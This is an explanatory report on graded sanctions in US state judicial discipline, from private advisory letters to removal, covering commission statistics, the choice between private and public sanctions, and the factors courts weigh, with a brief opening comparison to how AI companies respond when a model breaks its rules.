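# Graded sanctions in judicial discipline, from private admonition to removal, and graded remedies for AI systems

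## The sanctions, who imposes them and how often

Judicial discipline is how a state responds when a judge breaks the ethical rules of the office. Each US state runs its own system, and most have a range of sanctions, which are formal responses to proven misconduct. They include a confidential letter for a small lapse, a published rebuke for a worse one, suspension without pay and, most severe, removal from office. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a related choice when a model breaks a published rule for its behaviour, since they can train it further, restrict its use or take it out of service. The practice is older for judges. State conduct commissions, which handle complaints against judges, have chosen among graded responses since 1960 and have published many of their reasons.

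A code of judicial conduct sets standards for how judges behave in and out of court. California's constitution requires the state supreme court to write one for judges "both on and off the bench" and for candidates in judicial elections. The California Commission on Judicial Performance's *2025 Annual Report* lists typical breaches, such as yelling or swearing in the courtroom, discussing a case with only one of the parties, sitting in a case where the judge has a financial interest, taking too long to decide, and commenting in public on a pending case. Off the bench, a judge can be disciplined for substance abuse, running a private business with court resources, or using the title for personal advantage.

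A wrong ruling is normally not misconduct. A party who thinks the judge misread the law or the facts has to appeal, and a conduct commission has no power to change the decision.

Courts say that they do not discipline judges in order to punish them, and Cynthia Gray (2002), in *A Study of State Judicial Discipline Sanctions*, cites rulings from eight states to that effect. The courts' stated purpose is to preserve the integrity of the judicial system and public confidence in it and, where necessary, to protect the public from unfit judges. But the more specific reasons Gray found include impressing on the judge how serious the misconduct was and deterring that judge and others, which are also ordinary reasons for punishment. The stated purpose still affects how severe a sanction courts choose, because they ask what the public needs and only indirectly what the judge deserves.

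Judicial discipline aims to support public confidence in the courts, but almost nobody in focus groups held in 2023 knew that codes of judicial conduct existed, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Judicial conduct commission data now available using interactive tool* (2025). Participants' confidence in the courts rose when they learned of the codes.

### Who investigates and who decides

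California created the first conduct commission in 1960, and most other states followed between 1965 and 1980. Before commissions existed, states relied mainly on impeachment and other cumbersome procedures that could end only in removal. Every state now has a commission, though some call it a board, council, committee or court. Commissions usually include judges, lawyers and members of the public, in varying proportions. California's originally had nine members, five of them judges. Since a 1994 constitutional amendment, it has had eleven members, including six lay people.

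Anyone may complain to the California commission, even anonymously, and the commission can also act on a news report. For each complaint, the members ask whether the alleged facts, if true and not otherwise explained, would amount to misconduct. If so, staff interview witnesses, read court records and sometimes observe in court. Unless this investigation shows the complaint to be unfounded, the judge receives a letter setting out the allegations and has 20 days to answer. The commission can then close the case or propose one of the milder sanctions, which the judge may accept or contest. In serious cases, it files public formal charges and holds a hearing, often before three special masters (experienced judges whom the state supreme court appoints to take the evidence).

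The usual standard of proof is clear and convincing evidence, which is stricter than the "more likely than not" standard of an ordinary civil suit but less strict than the "beyond a reasonable doubt" standard of a criminal trial. California's version requires enough evidence to sustain the charge "to a reasonable certainty". Gray notes that some states accept the lower civil standard.

*Judicial Misconduct Procedures in All Fifty States and the District of Columbia* (2024), from the Office of Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, shows that states differ in how much a judicial conduct commission can do on its own. In Alaska, Hawaii, Iowa and Louisiana, the commission recommends discipline and the state's highest court imposes it. Maryland's commission can issue a public reprimand itself but must go to the court for any heavier sanction. Connecticut's can suspend a judge for up to a year. In California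 and Kentucky, the commission can order removal, and the court is involved only on review. In Alabama, Delaware and Illinois, one body investigates and a special court or commission judges the case.

Under nearly all of these arrangements, the highest court makes the final decision on the sanction, or can choose to. One reason is constitutional. Louisiana's supreme court held in 1995 that the state's removal process gave it "the duty to preserve the integrity of the bench". In some states, including California, the court also wrote the code that the judge has broken. The reviewing court typically looks at the record afresh and may impose a heavier or lighter sanction than the commission chose. Courts differ in how much weight they give the commission's view. Gray quotes an Arizona decision that gives it "great deference" and a Utah decision that gives it none.

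A court can reject a sanction that the judge and the conduct commission have agreed on and impose a harsher one. In *In re Thornhill*, which Missouri's conduct commission sent to the state Supreme Court on November 14, 2025, Judge Matthew Thornhill had admitted the charges and waived a hearing. He and the commission jointly proposed that he be suspended without pay for six months, serve 18 more months on the bench, and then resign. The court refused, citing his repeated political statements in the courtroom, and ordered his immediate removal.

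Some states are exceptions to the highest court's control over sanctions. In Alabama, the supreme court may not reduce or reject the sanction chosen by the Court of the Judiciary if the evidence supports the charges. Gray counted this as the only exception in 2002, but Illinois appears to be another, since the Office of Senator Sheldon Whitehouse describes the Illinois Courts Commission's decisions as final. Colorado has also moved away from the usual pattern. Its formal proceedings used to follow rules issued by the state supreme court, according to the Colorado Commission on Judicial Discipline. Amendment H, passed in 2024, gave the hearings to a separate board of four judges, four lawyers and four citizens. The board's decisions stand unless someone shows a legal or factual error, according to the National Center for State Courts.

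A complaint against a member of the highest court itself needs some other reviewer. California uses a panel of lower-court judges, drawn at random.

### The range of sanctions

A case before California's commission can end in six ways. The table lists them from mildest to most severe, with the number of each in 2025 and from 2016 through 2025.

| Outcome | What it consists of | Public? | 2025 | 2016–2025 |
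|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close (dismissal) | No action against the judge | No | 1,752 | 13,216 |
| Advisory letter | A letter that urges caution or disapproves of relatively minor misconduct | No | 12 | 173 |
| Private admonishment | A notice to the judge with a description of more serious misconduct and the commission's conclusions | No | 9 | 88 |
| Public admonishment | A published notice of the misconduct and the findings | Yes | 10 | 48 |
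| Public censure | A published notice for graver misconduct; for a former judge the commission can add a bar on court assignments | Yes | 3 | 15 |
| Removal or involuntary retirement | Loss of office after a hearing: removal for the worst misconduct, retirement for lasting disability | Yes | 0 removals | 4 removals |

Involuntary retirement shares a line with removal because both end a judge's tenure, but it answers incapacity and carries no finding of fault.

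The list does not include suspension, so the heaviest sanction that leaves a judge in office is a published document. The commission can suspend a judge while formal charges are pending if there is substantial evidence that the judge's continued service threatens serious harm to the public or to the administration of justice, but this interim suspension is a precaution, not a sanction.

The American Bar Association's *Rule 6. Grounds For Discipline; Sanctions Imposed; Deferred Discipline*, part of a set of model rules that states may adopt or adapt, lists seven measures. Only the highest court may impose five of them: removal, suspension, limits on the judge's duties, lawyer discipline and public reprimand. The other two, private admonition and a deferred discipline agreement, require the judge's consent. Under a deferred discipline agreement, the judge agrees to treatment, education or another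 corrective step, confidentially and before any formal charge.

California's six outcomes do not include limits on a judge's duties. According to the association's commentary, these limits are meant for a judge who can still serve well in a particular court, on a particular kind of case, or while attending a counselling programme. Lawyer discipline affects the person's licence to practise law and can go as far as disbarment. The association does not want removal to lead automatically to disbarment, and would have the court decide on the facts of each case.

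California has something close to deferred discipline, though it is not on the list. When an investigation finds a problem with how a judge treats people in court, the commission can suspend the case for up to two years while a trained mentor judge works confidentially with the judge. The commission then considers the result when it decides the case. If the bad behaviour recurs, the commission may count the earlier mentoring against the judge.

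Sanctions have different names in different states, and the same name can mean different things. A censure in California is always public and is the last step before removal. In Colorado a censure can be private, according to the Colorado Commission on Judicial Discipline's *Annual Report 2025*. The mildest response there is a "dismissal with concern", a confidential letter that educates the judge on an ethical duty. The Texas State Commission on Judicial Conduct issues both private reprimands and private admonitions. In Kansas a commission panel can send a letter of caution or a cease-and-desist order. New York calls its advisory letters cautionary letters. Where a state has both reprimand and censure, censure is usually more severe, but the order depends on the state's rules.

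Not every state's disciplinary system includes the most severe sanctions. In February 2025, the National Center for State Courts counted 44 states, plus the District of Columbia, where removal was available as a disciplinary sanction, and 40 jurisdictions where suspension without pay was available. In Massachusetts, only the legislature can remove a judge. At least 16 states automatically bar a removed judge from ever holding judicial office again, according to the center's *When a judge gets removed from office*, while South Carolina, Washington and Louisiana let former judges petition to return. Michigan's supreme court has held that it has no power to impose a permanent bar.

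### How often commissions use them

In 2025 the California commission considered 1,778 new complaints against 1,166 judges, some of them former judges. The state has 1,868 judgeships, so a complaint is close to a normal event in a judicial career.

Very few complaints lead to a sanction. The commission concluded 1,786 cases during the year, some of them from earlier years, and closed 1,683 (94%) at first review. Many of those alleged only legal error or expressed unhappiness with a ruling. It investigated the other 103 to a disposition, closing 69 without discipline and sanctioning the judge in 34: 12 advisory letters, nine private admonishments, ten public admonishments, three censures and no removals.

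Of all concluded cases, 1.9% ended in a sanction, or 33% of those that got past first review. The second figure is the better guide to how the commission treats plausible allegations, but neither measures how much misconduct there is. Litigants and their families and friends brought 87% of the concluded complaints and lawyers brought 5%. Judges and court staff, who watch a judge work every day, brought only 2%.

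Poor demeanour was the most common ground for discipline in 2025, with 20 instances. Bias or the appearance of bias followed with 18, seven of them directed at a particular class of people.

From 2016 to 2025 the commission imposed 328 sanctions, of which 261, about 80%, were private. It removed four judges, one each in 2016, 2020, 2021 and 2024. The yearly total of sanctions ranged from 19 to 45 with no clear trend, although new complaints rose by 44% over the period. The 13 public sanctions in 2025 were the most in any of the ten years, so that year's fairly even split (21 private, 13 public) is not typical.

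The four removals in a decade also understate how many judges left under pressure. Another 22 retired or resigned with proceedings pending, and the commission closed their cases. Some departures are counted as censures. Judge Michael Carrozzo of Santa Barbara, for example, accepted a censure in April 2025 and agreed to resign that September and never hold judicial office again.

National figures cover public outcomes only. Gray put them at roughly 100 judges a year, and at about 104 for 2001. For 2023 the National Center for State Courts' *Judicial Conduct Reporter* (2024) counted about 121 public dispositions:

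- 75 public rebukes (33 reprimands, 24 admonishments, 16 censures and two warnings)
- 15 agreements to resign or retire and never return to judicial office
- ten suspensions without pay, from seven days to a year
- seven removals
- four orders barring former judges from judicial office
- ten others, among them cease-and-desist orders and lawyer discipline

The 2001 count closely resembles the 2023 one, with 73 public rebukes, 14 suspensions and eight removals, although the two use slightly different categories and a single year can mislead when the numbers are this small. The clearest difference is in agreed departures, of which Gray found six. Settlement in general seems to have become more common. About 60% of the 2023 cases ended by agreement, while about 45% of the 2001 cases rested on the judge's consent or on agreed facts.

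States rarely remove judges. From 1980 through 2022, they removed about 470 through disciplinary proceedings, or about 11 a year nationwide. Removals are also unevenly distributed. Five of the seven judges who lost office in 2023 were non-lawyer justices of New York's town and village courts.

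## Choosing between a private and a public sanction

A commission that finds misconduct has to decide whether anyone besides the judge will learn of it. California's commission kept about four in five of its sanctions private over the past decade. In *Oberholzer v. Commission on Judicial Performance* (1999), the California Supreme Court noted that advisory letters, which are private, range from "a mild suggestion to a severe rebuke". A letter can be as harsh as a published admonishment and differ in practice only in who can read it.

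In California, complaints and investigations stay confidential until the commission files formal charges. From then on, the charges, later filings and any hearing are open to the public.

### The private measures

The California Commission on Judicial Performance sends advisory letters about conduct that was isolated or relatively minor. It may also send one about more serious conduct if the judge understands the problem and has taken steps to improve. The judge first receives a tentative letter and has 30 days to accept it or object. A judge who objects can appear before the commission. The commission may then drop the matter or confirm the letter without the judge's consent, but it cannot respond to the objection with a heavier sanction.

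Other states attach similar advice to a dismissal. The Texas State Commission on Judicial Conduct closed 26 cases in fiscal year 2025 with a caution about technical or trivial violations. When Michigan's commission finds too little to justify a formal complaint, Rule 9.223 of the Michigan Court Rules lets it formally dismiss the case with a letter of explanation or caution.

A private admonition is for more serious misconduct. The American Bar Association's model rules require the judge's consent, but commissions in California and Texas can act without it. In California, a judge can contest the sanction by demanding formal proceedings, which are public. In Texas, the judge has 30 days to ask for a panel of three appellate justices, who hear the case afresh on a public record and may impose a heavier sanction. A judge who mainly wants to keep the matter quiet therefore has a reason to accept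 a private sanction even if it seems wrong.

The person who complained to the California commission learns only that it took "appropriate corrective action", and the public sees an anonymous summary. The US president, the governor of any state and California's Commission on Judicial Appointments can obtain the full text of an advisory letter or private admonishment when they are considering the judge for a judicial appointment. Voters cannot obtain it, although California's trial judges stand for election. Part 9.200 of the Michigan Court Rules requires that state's commission to tell the chief judge when it cautions or admonishes a magistrate or referee, but not when it only sends an explanation.

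A private sanction can still count in a later case. California's commission may treat it as an aggravating factor, especially if the judge has repeated the same conduct. In Texas, private sanctions are admissible in later disciplinary proceedings under a provision that the legislature considered changing in 2025. Some narrower rules let a later panel consider a private admonition only when it chooses the sanction. Under such a rule, an old admonition for shouting at lawyers cannot help prove that the judge shouted again, but it can justify a heavier sanction once other evidence has proved the new misconduct.

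A deferred discipline agreement requires the judge's consent. The judge can avoid a sanction by completing the agreed treatment or training, but can still face the original complaint otherwise. The Colorado Commission on Judicial Discipline has a similar diversion programme, which can include training or mentorship. Michigan's commission can do something comparable without an agreement, by dismissing a case on conditions it sets, including a period of monitoring.

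The Texas commission can also order education. It assigns a mentor judge to teach the judge one-on-one about particular subjects within a set time, and the mentor reports back on progress. It can order training on other matters, such as anger management or sexual harassment. The order can stand alone or accompany a private or public sanction. Under Texas law, even a stand-alone order counts as a sanction, so the judge can appeal it and a later panel can take it into account.

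California's monitoring and mentoring programmes operate while an investigation is still open. Monitoring is for persistent but correctable problems, such as how a judge treats people in court. The commission tells the judge in writing what kind of behaviour it will monitor. For up to two years, it may then observe the courtroom, review documents and interview people who have appeared there, all without the judge's consent.

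By contrast, the commission offers mentoring to help eligible judges. It started the programme in Northern California in 2016 and extended it to Southern California in 2020. Neither monitoring nor mentoring resolves the case, and the commission can count earlier mentoring against a judge who repeats the conduct. In 2025 it paused one investigation for monitoring and none for mentoring.

### Which cases stay private

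Misconduct is most likely to stay private if it was minor and isolated, and if the judge admits it and can correct it. A case does not have to meet every condition, because a judge's efforts to improve can make up for fairly serious misconduct.

In one easy case, California's commission sent an advisory letter in 2025 to a judge who had decided two family law matters more than 90 days after they were ready for decision. California judges may not draw their salary while a decision is that late. The judge had unknowingly filed false affidavits about this, but reported the delays.

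A private sanction is harder to justify in a Texas case described in the State Commission on Judicial Conduct's *Private Sanctions Issued FY 2025*. A county judge made a litigant someone's guardian although the litigant had not applied and the other side had received no formal notice. The judge had also discussed the merits with the litigant while the lawyers were absent. The commission found a lack of professional competence, which teaching can fix, and issued a private order of additional education with no reprimand. But a guardian can have great power over another person's life, so the error's possible effects were not minor.

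Michigan's commission privately disciplined 13 judges and one referee in 2025, according to the USA TODAY Network's *Michigan judicial misconduct report details private discipline in 2025* (2026). It sent five explanations, seven cautions and two admonishments. Nearly half of the 14 had taken too long over their work, including one who took almost four years to rule after a trial without a jury.

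The network identified one of the cautioned judges, J. Cedric Simpson, from earlier news coverage. When a defendant kept cursing in court, Simpson repeatedly gave him 93-day jail terms for contempt, 558 days in all. State law allows no more than 93 days and bars consecutive terms. Simpson later cut the total to a single 93-day term, studied the law of contempt and shared what he learned with local lawyers. Those steps support a private caution, but the unlawful sentence put the defendant's liberty at stake, and the Michigan Supreme Court had already suspended Simpson for nine months over different misconduct. Keeping the caution private also achieved little, because the incident had gone viral in 2024.

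Michigan's two admonishments, which rank above a caution, went to judges with a series of problems. One judge had failed to report properly that a person no longer owed child support, which led to an improper arrest warrant. The same judge had also held hearings late and signed conflicting orders. The commission seems to have treated a pattern of neglect as worse than one very serious error that the judge then worked to correct.

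A private sanction is hardest to defend in a 2025 California case. A judge made condescending and sarcastic remarks to unrepresented defendants in three criminal matters. Some of the remarks gave the appearance of bias based on race or national origin. The judge had already been disciplined for similar misconduct, but the commission still chose a private admonishment. In mitigation, the judge had completed the mentoring programme. If the remarks came before the mentoring, the commission may have believed the mentoring had solved the problem. But the misconduct was neither minor nor isolated, and earlier discipline had failed to stop it. A later defendant who suspects this judge of bias has no way to learn of the finding.

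### Early correction or hidden misconduct

Commissions defend private sanctions as a way to act early. California's commission says it designs private admonishments partly to correct problems before they recur or get worse. This is a good argument for a first, small lapse, because the judge has little reason to fight the finding and other judges can learn from an anonymous summary. The general counsel of Michigan's commission told the USA TODAY Network that the commission publishes its summaries mainly for education.

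The objection to private sanctions is that outsiders cannot check whether a commission has kept the right cases private. The Nerve's *Summaries of judicial ethics complaints released, but secrecy remains* reported that South Carolina's supreme court issued no public reprimands, fixed-term suspensions or removals in the year to June 2025. That record could reflect either good behaviour by judges or misconduct that was handled privately.

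Two sets of California cases show that checking is hard even where a commission publishes summaries. Both come from dependency court, which decides whether a child should be taken from its parents. In December 2025 California's commission publicly admonished Judge Debra Archuleta of Los Angeles for her conduct in seven dependency matters. She had been discourteous to parents, children and lawyers, had phoned a treatment centre from the bench to investigate facts herself, and had held important discussions off the record. She had also been disciplined before.

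Two years earlier, according to its *Private Discipline Summaries*, the California Commission on Judicial Performance had privately admonished a judge who held hearings in "numerous dependency matters" without properly notifying the people affected or letting them testify or cross-examine witnesses. This appears at least as serious as Archuleta's conduct, because it denied families any chance to be heard. The summary mentions no prior discipline, which may explain the difference. But it is only one sentence long, and the commission acknowledges omitting or obscuring details to protect confidentiality.

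Publicity may also bring in more complaints. Michigan's commission received just under 700 in 2025, the first time since 2017 that the number had passed 550. In its annual report, the commission suggested that an unusual number of public cases had made people aware that it existed. People do need to know about the commission to complain to it, but this is weak evidence, since other things could have caused the rise.

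### When private sanctions pile up

The clearest sign that a private sanction was the wrong choice is a later sanction for the same kind of conduct. Of the nine private admonishments that California's commission issued in 2025, five went to judges with prior discipline, and in four of those cases the earlier misconduct was similar. The summaries of the 33 private admonishments from 2019 through 2023 mention prior discipline in only six. With only nine cases, the 2025 figure may be partly chance. The commission also does not specify whether the earlier sanctions were private. Determining whether milder sanctions reduce repeat misconduct overall would require figures on judges who did not offend again.

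Anonymity makes such patterns hard for the public to see. In 2020 the commission privately admonished a previously disciplined judge for social media accounts that cast doubt on the judge's impartiality and for a post that promoted someone else's financial interests. In 2025 it privately admonished a judge for posts that promoted a business and suggested alignment with law enforcement, and noted that the judge had been disciplined before for similar misconduct. Only the commission knows whether these were the same judge, so only the commission can notice when private discipline has failed.

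Texas has responded by limiting each judge to one private sanction. This limit is not in Senate Bill 293, the state's 2025 law on judicial discipline, although an earlier version of the bill would have abolished private sanctions from January 2026. The Senate passed that version and a House committee kept the provision, but the final law dropped it. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), a section-by-section summary of the enacted text, lists no such change.

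SB 293 did add to the consequences of public sanctions. Retired judges who want temporary assignments must swear that they have no public reprimand or censure, and now also that they have had no more than one public sanction of any other kind. Private sanctions do not count. The law also sets separate rules for judges who persistently or wilfully break the state's rules on setting bail. If the commission publicly reprimands such a judge, it must notify other officials. If it starts formal proceedings, it has 21 days to recommend that the state supreme court suspend the judge.

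The limit on private sanctions is in a constitutional amendment that the Texas Legislature put to voters in November 2025 and that took effect on January 1, 2026. The commission may now issue a private sanction only to a judge who has never had one under the new provision, and only if the complaint does not allege a crime. Three details of the wording matter:

- An order for training uses up the one private sanction, just as a reprimand does. A judge who privately receives extra coursework for a missed class will face a public sanction next time.
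- The complaint's allegation decides whether the private route is open. If someone alleges a crime and the commission finds only rudeness, any sanction for the rudeness must be public.
- Read literally, the limit ignores private sanctions from before 2026, because the commission issued those under the old provision. A judge who already had several could receive one more.

The commission had begun to move away from private sanctions before the amendment. The table gives how many cases it closed with each kind of sanction, including orders for education.

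| Fiscal year | Private | Public | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 38 | 28 | 58% |
| 2023 | 27 | 18 | 60% |
| 2024 | 11 | 24 | 31% |
| 2025 | 12 | 42 | 22% |

Another table in the same annual report puts the 2025 split at 13 private and 41 public, which hardly changes the overall pattern. Much of the 2025 increase came from public admonitions, the mildest public sanction in Texas, which rose from 12 to 32. Public sanctions were also rising in California, where the Daily Journal's *Judicial watchdog signals tougher stance as retirements no longer shield judges* (2026) reports 13 in 2025, compared with 17 in the previous three years combined.

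A strict limit like the one in Texas prevents a commission from repeatedly disciplining the same judge in private for the same thing. It also removes discretion in cases where a second private warning would be sensible, such as two unrelated small lapses ten years apart. The Texas commission can still avoid the limit by dismissing a complaint with a caution, because the amendment restricts sanctions and does not mention such dismissals. If they rise well above the 26 of fiscal 2025, some misconduct that used to bring a private sanction may be going unsanctioned.

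## Weighing how serious the misconduct is

How heavy a sanction should be, and often whether it can stay private, depends on how serious the misconduct was. Many commissions and courts judge seriousness by weighing an open-ended list of factors together, as the case seems to require. Alaska's supreme court uses a more structured method. It first works out a starting sanction from the duty the judge broke, the judge's state of mind and the harm, then considers facts that support a heavier or lighter sanction.

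### The open lists

The best-known list comes from *In Re Disciplinary Proceeding Against Deming* (1987). Mark Deming, a Washington judge, had sexually harassed women who appeared in his courtroom or worked under him. He asked for a reprimand or censure, on the ground that he had acknowledged an improper relationship with a probation employee and had cooperated with the commission. The state supreme court held that removal was the right sanction and named ten factors that it would consider:

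- whether the misconduct was isolated or part of a pattern
- its nature, extent and frequency
- whether it happened in the courtroom
- whether the judge was acting officially or in private life
- whether the judge has acknowledged that the acts occurred
- whether the judge has tried to change
- how long the judge has served
- whether anyone had complained about the judge before
- how the misconduct affects the integrity of the courts and respect for them
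- how far the judge exploited the office to satisfy personal desires

The court said other factors could matter too, and it did not assign a weight to any of the ten. For length of service, it did not even say whether a long career should count for or against the judge.

Washington's commission wrote the factors into its own rules with some changes. According to Gray, it replaced the factor of earlier complaints with earlier public discipline, which is fairer to judges because anyone can complain, and added cooperation with the investigation. The rule now also covers injury to other people and flagrant, intentional violations of the oath of office, as the state supreme court explained in *In re Ruzumna* (April 2026).

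Pennsylvania has adopted all ten factors, and its Court of Judicial Discipline discussed each in a sentence or two in *In re Muth* (2019). Arizona's commission adopted many of them and added others, including whether the judge was ill or in personal difficulty at the time. Bodies in Illinois, Louisiana and Utah have also used the list.

California's longer list, in Policy Declaration 7.1 of the state's Commission on Judicial Performance (1997), dates from 2008 and has nine factors about the misconduct and seven about the judge. Several have no counterpart among the original ten, such as whether the misconduct was dishonest, whether it was intentional or negligent, and whether the judge has a reputation for fairness. The commission decides in each case which factors apply and how much they count.

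Michigan's supreme court took a different approach in *In re Brown*. Each of its seven factors compares two kinds of misconduct and identifies the worse one:

- A pattern is worse than an isolated instance.
- Misconduct on the bench is usually worse than the same misconduct off it.
- Harm to the actual administration of justice is worse than harm to appearances.
- Misconduct that affects neither justice nor its appearance is less serious than misconduct that does.
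- Premeditated misconduct is worse than spontaneous misconduct.
- Preventing a court from finding the truth or reaching a just result is worse than causing delay.
- Unequal justice based on race, sex, religion or similar grounds is worse than a breach that disparages no such group.

All seven factors concern the misconduct itself, not the judge's remorse or past record. A commission can use them to decide whether each fact makes the misconduct more or less serious, but they do not establish which factor matters most. For example, a spontaneous insult from the bench is more serious than a planned one at a private dinner because of where it was made, but less serious because it was unplanned. The lack of a ranking matters less when nearly all the factors point the same way. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *In re Brennan* (2019), six of the seven favoured a heavier sanction for Judge Theresa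 Brennan, who had concealed how close she was to a detective in a murder case before her and had lied under oath. The court removed her from office.

### Alaska's two steps

Alaska's supreme court borrowed its method in 1990 from the American Bar Association's *Standards for Imposing Lawyer Sanctions*. The court determines which ethical duty the judge violated, what the judge's mental state was, and how much injury the misconduct caused or could have caused. These findings determine a presumptive sanction. The court then considers aggravating and mitigating factors, along with earlier cases, to decide whether to change it.

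The standards recognise three mental states. People act intentionally when they aim at a particular result, and knowingly when they are aware of what they are doing but do not have that aim. They act negligently when they miss a substantial risk that a reasonable person in their position would have noticed. The recommended sanction is more severe when the mental state is more culpable or the injury is greater. Gray gives the example of a lawyer who mishandles a client's property. The standards recommend an admonition if the lawyer is negligent and causes little or no harm, a reprimand if the negligence causes harm, suspension if the lawyer knew or should have known that the dealing was improper, and disbarment if the lawyer knowingly converted the property (treated it as the lawyer's own).

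In the 1990 case, a judge issued himself reduced-fare airline tickets under agreements that had ended. The court found negligence and almost no injury, so its baseline was a private reprimand. It then found six mitigating factors and no aggravating ones, and imposed that sanction.

Standards written for lawyers do not always fit judges. The judge with the airline tickets had created an appearance of impropriety, which lawyers generally have no duty to avoid, so the standards did not cover it. Alaska's commission complained of the same problem in *In the Disciplinary Matter Involving Honorable Timothy D. Dooley* (2016). Dooley, a judge in Nome, had made five offensive remarks in court. While asking jurors whether they could hear a domestic violence victim, he said that he couldn't "slap her around to make her talk louder". The commission described both Washington's ten factors and the association's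 method. It followed the association's method, but it also counted against Dooley that he had spoken in the courtroom and in his official capacity, considerations taken from Washington's list.

The table compares what the four methods cover. "Step one" and "step two" show where a fact enters Alaska's method.

| Fact | *Deming* | California | Michigan (*Brown*) | Alaska |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern or number of acts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Step two |
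| Official or private conduct | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Intent or negligence | No | Yes | Yes | Step one |
| Motive | Only exploiting the office | Yes | No | Step two |
| Injury to other people | No | Yes | No | Step one |
| Discrimination | No | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Acknowledgement or remorse | Yes | Yes | No | Step two |
| Cooperation | No | Yes | No | Step two |
| Past discipline | Past complaints | Yes | No | Step two |
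| Length of service or experience | Yes | Yes | No | Step two |
| Reputation | No | Yes | No | Step two |

### One late ruling under both methods

The facts of *In the Disciplinary Matter Involving Honorable Vanessa White* (2020) are simple enough to test both approaches. Alaska's judges must swear, before they are paid, that no matter has waited more than six months for their decision. A case before Judge White was ready for decision in late March 2018, but the court's software left it off her list of pending matters, as it had once done with another of her cases. In October the plaintiff asked for a ruling, and White had the request put in the file without reading it. She decided the case in February 2019, eight days after a second request. By then she had signed seven inaccurate pay affidavits.

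The Alaska court found that White had violated her duty to decide promptly. It found her negligent because the file was in her chambers and she knew the software could miss cases. It had no evidence of actual injury to the parties but held that unreasonable delay always carries potential injury. These findings made a public reprimand the presumptive sanction. The court counted two factors against her, her long experience and her failure to accept that her own habits had contributed to the delay. It also found five mitigating factors, including a clean record and the lack of a selfish motive, and left the sanction at a public reprimand.

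The *Deming* factors give no starting point when applied to the same facts. In White's favor, she had no disciplinary record, the misconduct happened outside the courtroom, and she had not exploited her office for personal desires. But she was acting in her official capacity and had 12 years' experience, which Washington would hold against her. The remaining factors could be argued either way. One overdue case looks isolated, but seven inaccurate affidavits look like a pattern. She admitted the facts but blamed the software. She ruled quickly once she noticed the problem, but she had not set up a safeguard after the earlier failure.

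Either a lighter or a heavier sanction than a reprimand would be consistent with the ten factors. A panel could reasonably stop at a private letter if it stressed the single case and the clean record. California's commission sent one in the similar case of the two late family law rulings, although that judge had reported the delays. The panel could go higher than a reprimand if it gave more weight to the affidavits and the unread request. Wisconsin's supreme court has suspended judges over repeated delays and false certifications, for 15 days in one case and six months in another.

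The methods would differ more if White had known the case was overdue when she signed. Alaska would treat her mental state as knowing rather than negligent, and the presumptive sanction would probably rise to suspension. None of the ten *Deming* factors is about knowledge, so a panel applying them would have to consider her knowledge under a broader factor, such as the nature of the misconduct.

Alaska's second step, by contrast, may matter less than its long list of factors suggests. It did not change the result in White's case, in Dooley's (where the court found three aggravating factors and five mitigating ones) or in the airline case. In all three, the result depended on how the court had classified the judge's mental state and the injury.

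### Factors that can count either way

Length of service is the clearest example of a factor that some courts count against a judge and others count in the judge's favor. In Washington, a long career usually counts against a judge because the judge has had time to learn the rules. Chief Justice Stephens (2025), in *In re Disciplinary Proceeding Against The Honorable Judge Tracy S. Flood*, treated less than four years' service as mitigating for a judge who had struggled to manage a court on her own. Elsewhere, judges have benefited from long careers without complaints. New York's highest court censured a judge instead of removing him as the commission wanted, noting that nobody had complained about him in 40 years.

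Both uses make sense, because experience affects what a judge should have known and a long clean record helps predict whether the judge will repeat the misconduct. But experience adds little when the wrong is obvious. David Ruzumna, a temporary judge in Washington, put another judge's signature stamp and the court seal on a typed note, hoping to get $10 off a $30 parking charge. The court in *Ruzumna* held his ten years of service against him, but it also said that a judge with any experience should know this was improper. If any experience was enough to know that, his ten years hardly made him more to blame.

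Reputation is a weaker guide to the risk of repeated misconduct. Judges often submit letters and testimony praising their work, which can help a commission tell a lapse from a habit. White's history of deciding cases on time made her late ruling look like an exception. Nebraska's supreme court once kept a judge in office because of an otherwise unblemished record. Missouri's supreme court, however, said in 1990 that intelligence, ability and diligence are the minimum to expect of any judge. In that case, sixteen lawyers had described a judge's abusive behaviour, and the court reasoned that his good conduct towards others did not disprove it.

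The Missouri court's reasoning is strongest when a judge is charged with mistreating people, because a judge who is cruel to strangers can still be charming to colleagues. Some lawyers who write in support may also expect to appear before the judge again. California's Commission on Judicial Performance partly addresses this problem by considering how long the writer has known the judge, how much contact they have had, and whether the writer signed under penalty of perjury.

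Courts value remorse mainly as a sign that a mild sanction will work. When Florida's supreme court removed an unrepentant judge in 1993, it said it could only presume that he would keep violating the code after a reprimand. But rewarding remorse raises a fairness problem when a judge denies the charge, because a judge who sincerely believes the charge is wrong cannot honestly express remorse and is put under pressure to confess.

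*12 Judges Removed in 2006* (Gray, 2007) describes a New York judge who held a litigant in contempt because the litigant's lawyer insisted on putting an incident on the record. The judge told the commission that he would "absolutely" do the same again. In 2006 the state's highest court said that a judge need not adopt "a posture of obeisance" but must recognise wrongdoing, because otherwise only a harsher sanction will prevent more of it. This rule works well when the facts are clear and the judge disputes only whether the conduct was wrong. It is much less fair to someone who denies that the events happened, because the finding of guilt then also becomes a reason for a heavier sanction.

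Even a sincere apology can be weak evidence. Dooley expressed no remorse until the week before his hearing, and his lawyer then blamed the court system for giving him too little help in a one-judge town. The commission had informally disciplined an Arizona judge four times before, and she had acknowledged her conduct each time, so the state's supreme court gave her remorse little weight. Actual change is better evidence, and the *Deming* list rightly treats it as a separate factor. In *Muth*, where a judge had viewed sexual images in his chambers, the court noted his contrition and that nobody had reported another incident while the case was pending.

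Failing to cooperate can matter more than the original misconduct. Gray found eight New York cases in which judges had failed to pass on court funds or make required reports to the state. The commission said failing to pass on the money would by itself warrant an admonition or censure. It removed these judges because they had also ignored its letters and failed to appear for testimony. Removal is defensible here, since a commission cannot do its work if judges refuse to answer, and judges expect others to obey legal orders. But it is a much heavier sanction than admonition or censure, and the added conduct harmed no litigant.

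The main danger in weighing cooperation is that a commission will mistake a vigorous defence for obstruction. In *Ruzumna* the Washington court said that refusing to settle, or defending strongly against the charges, is not a failure to cooperate. It counted this factor against Ruzumna only because he had lied, claiming that the note was a joke covered in other stamps. As another safeguard, California's rules let the commission consider cooperation when it chooses a sanction but not when it decides what the evidence proves.

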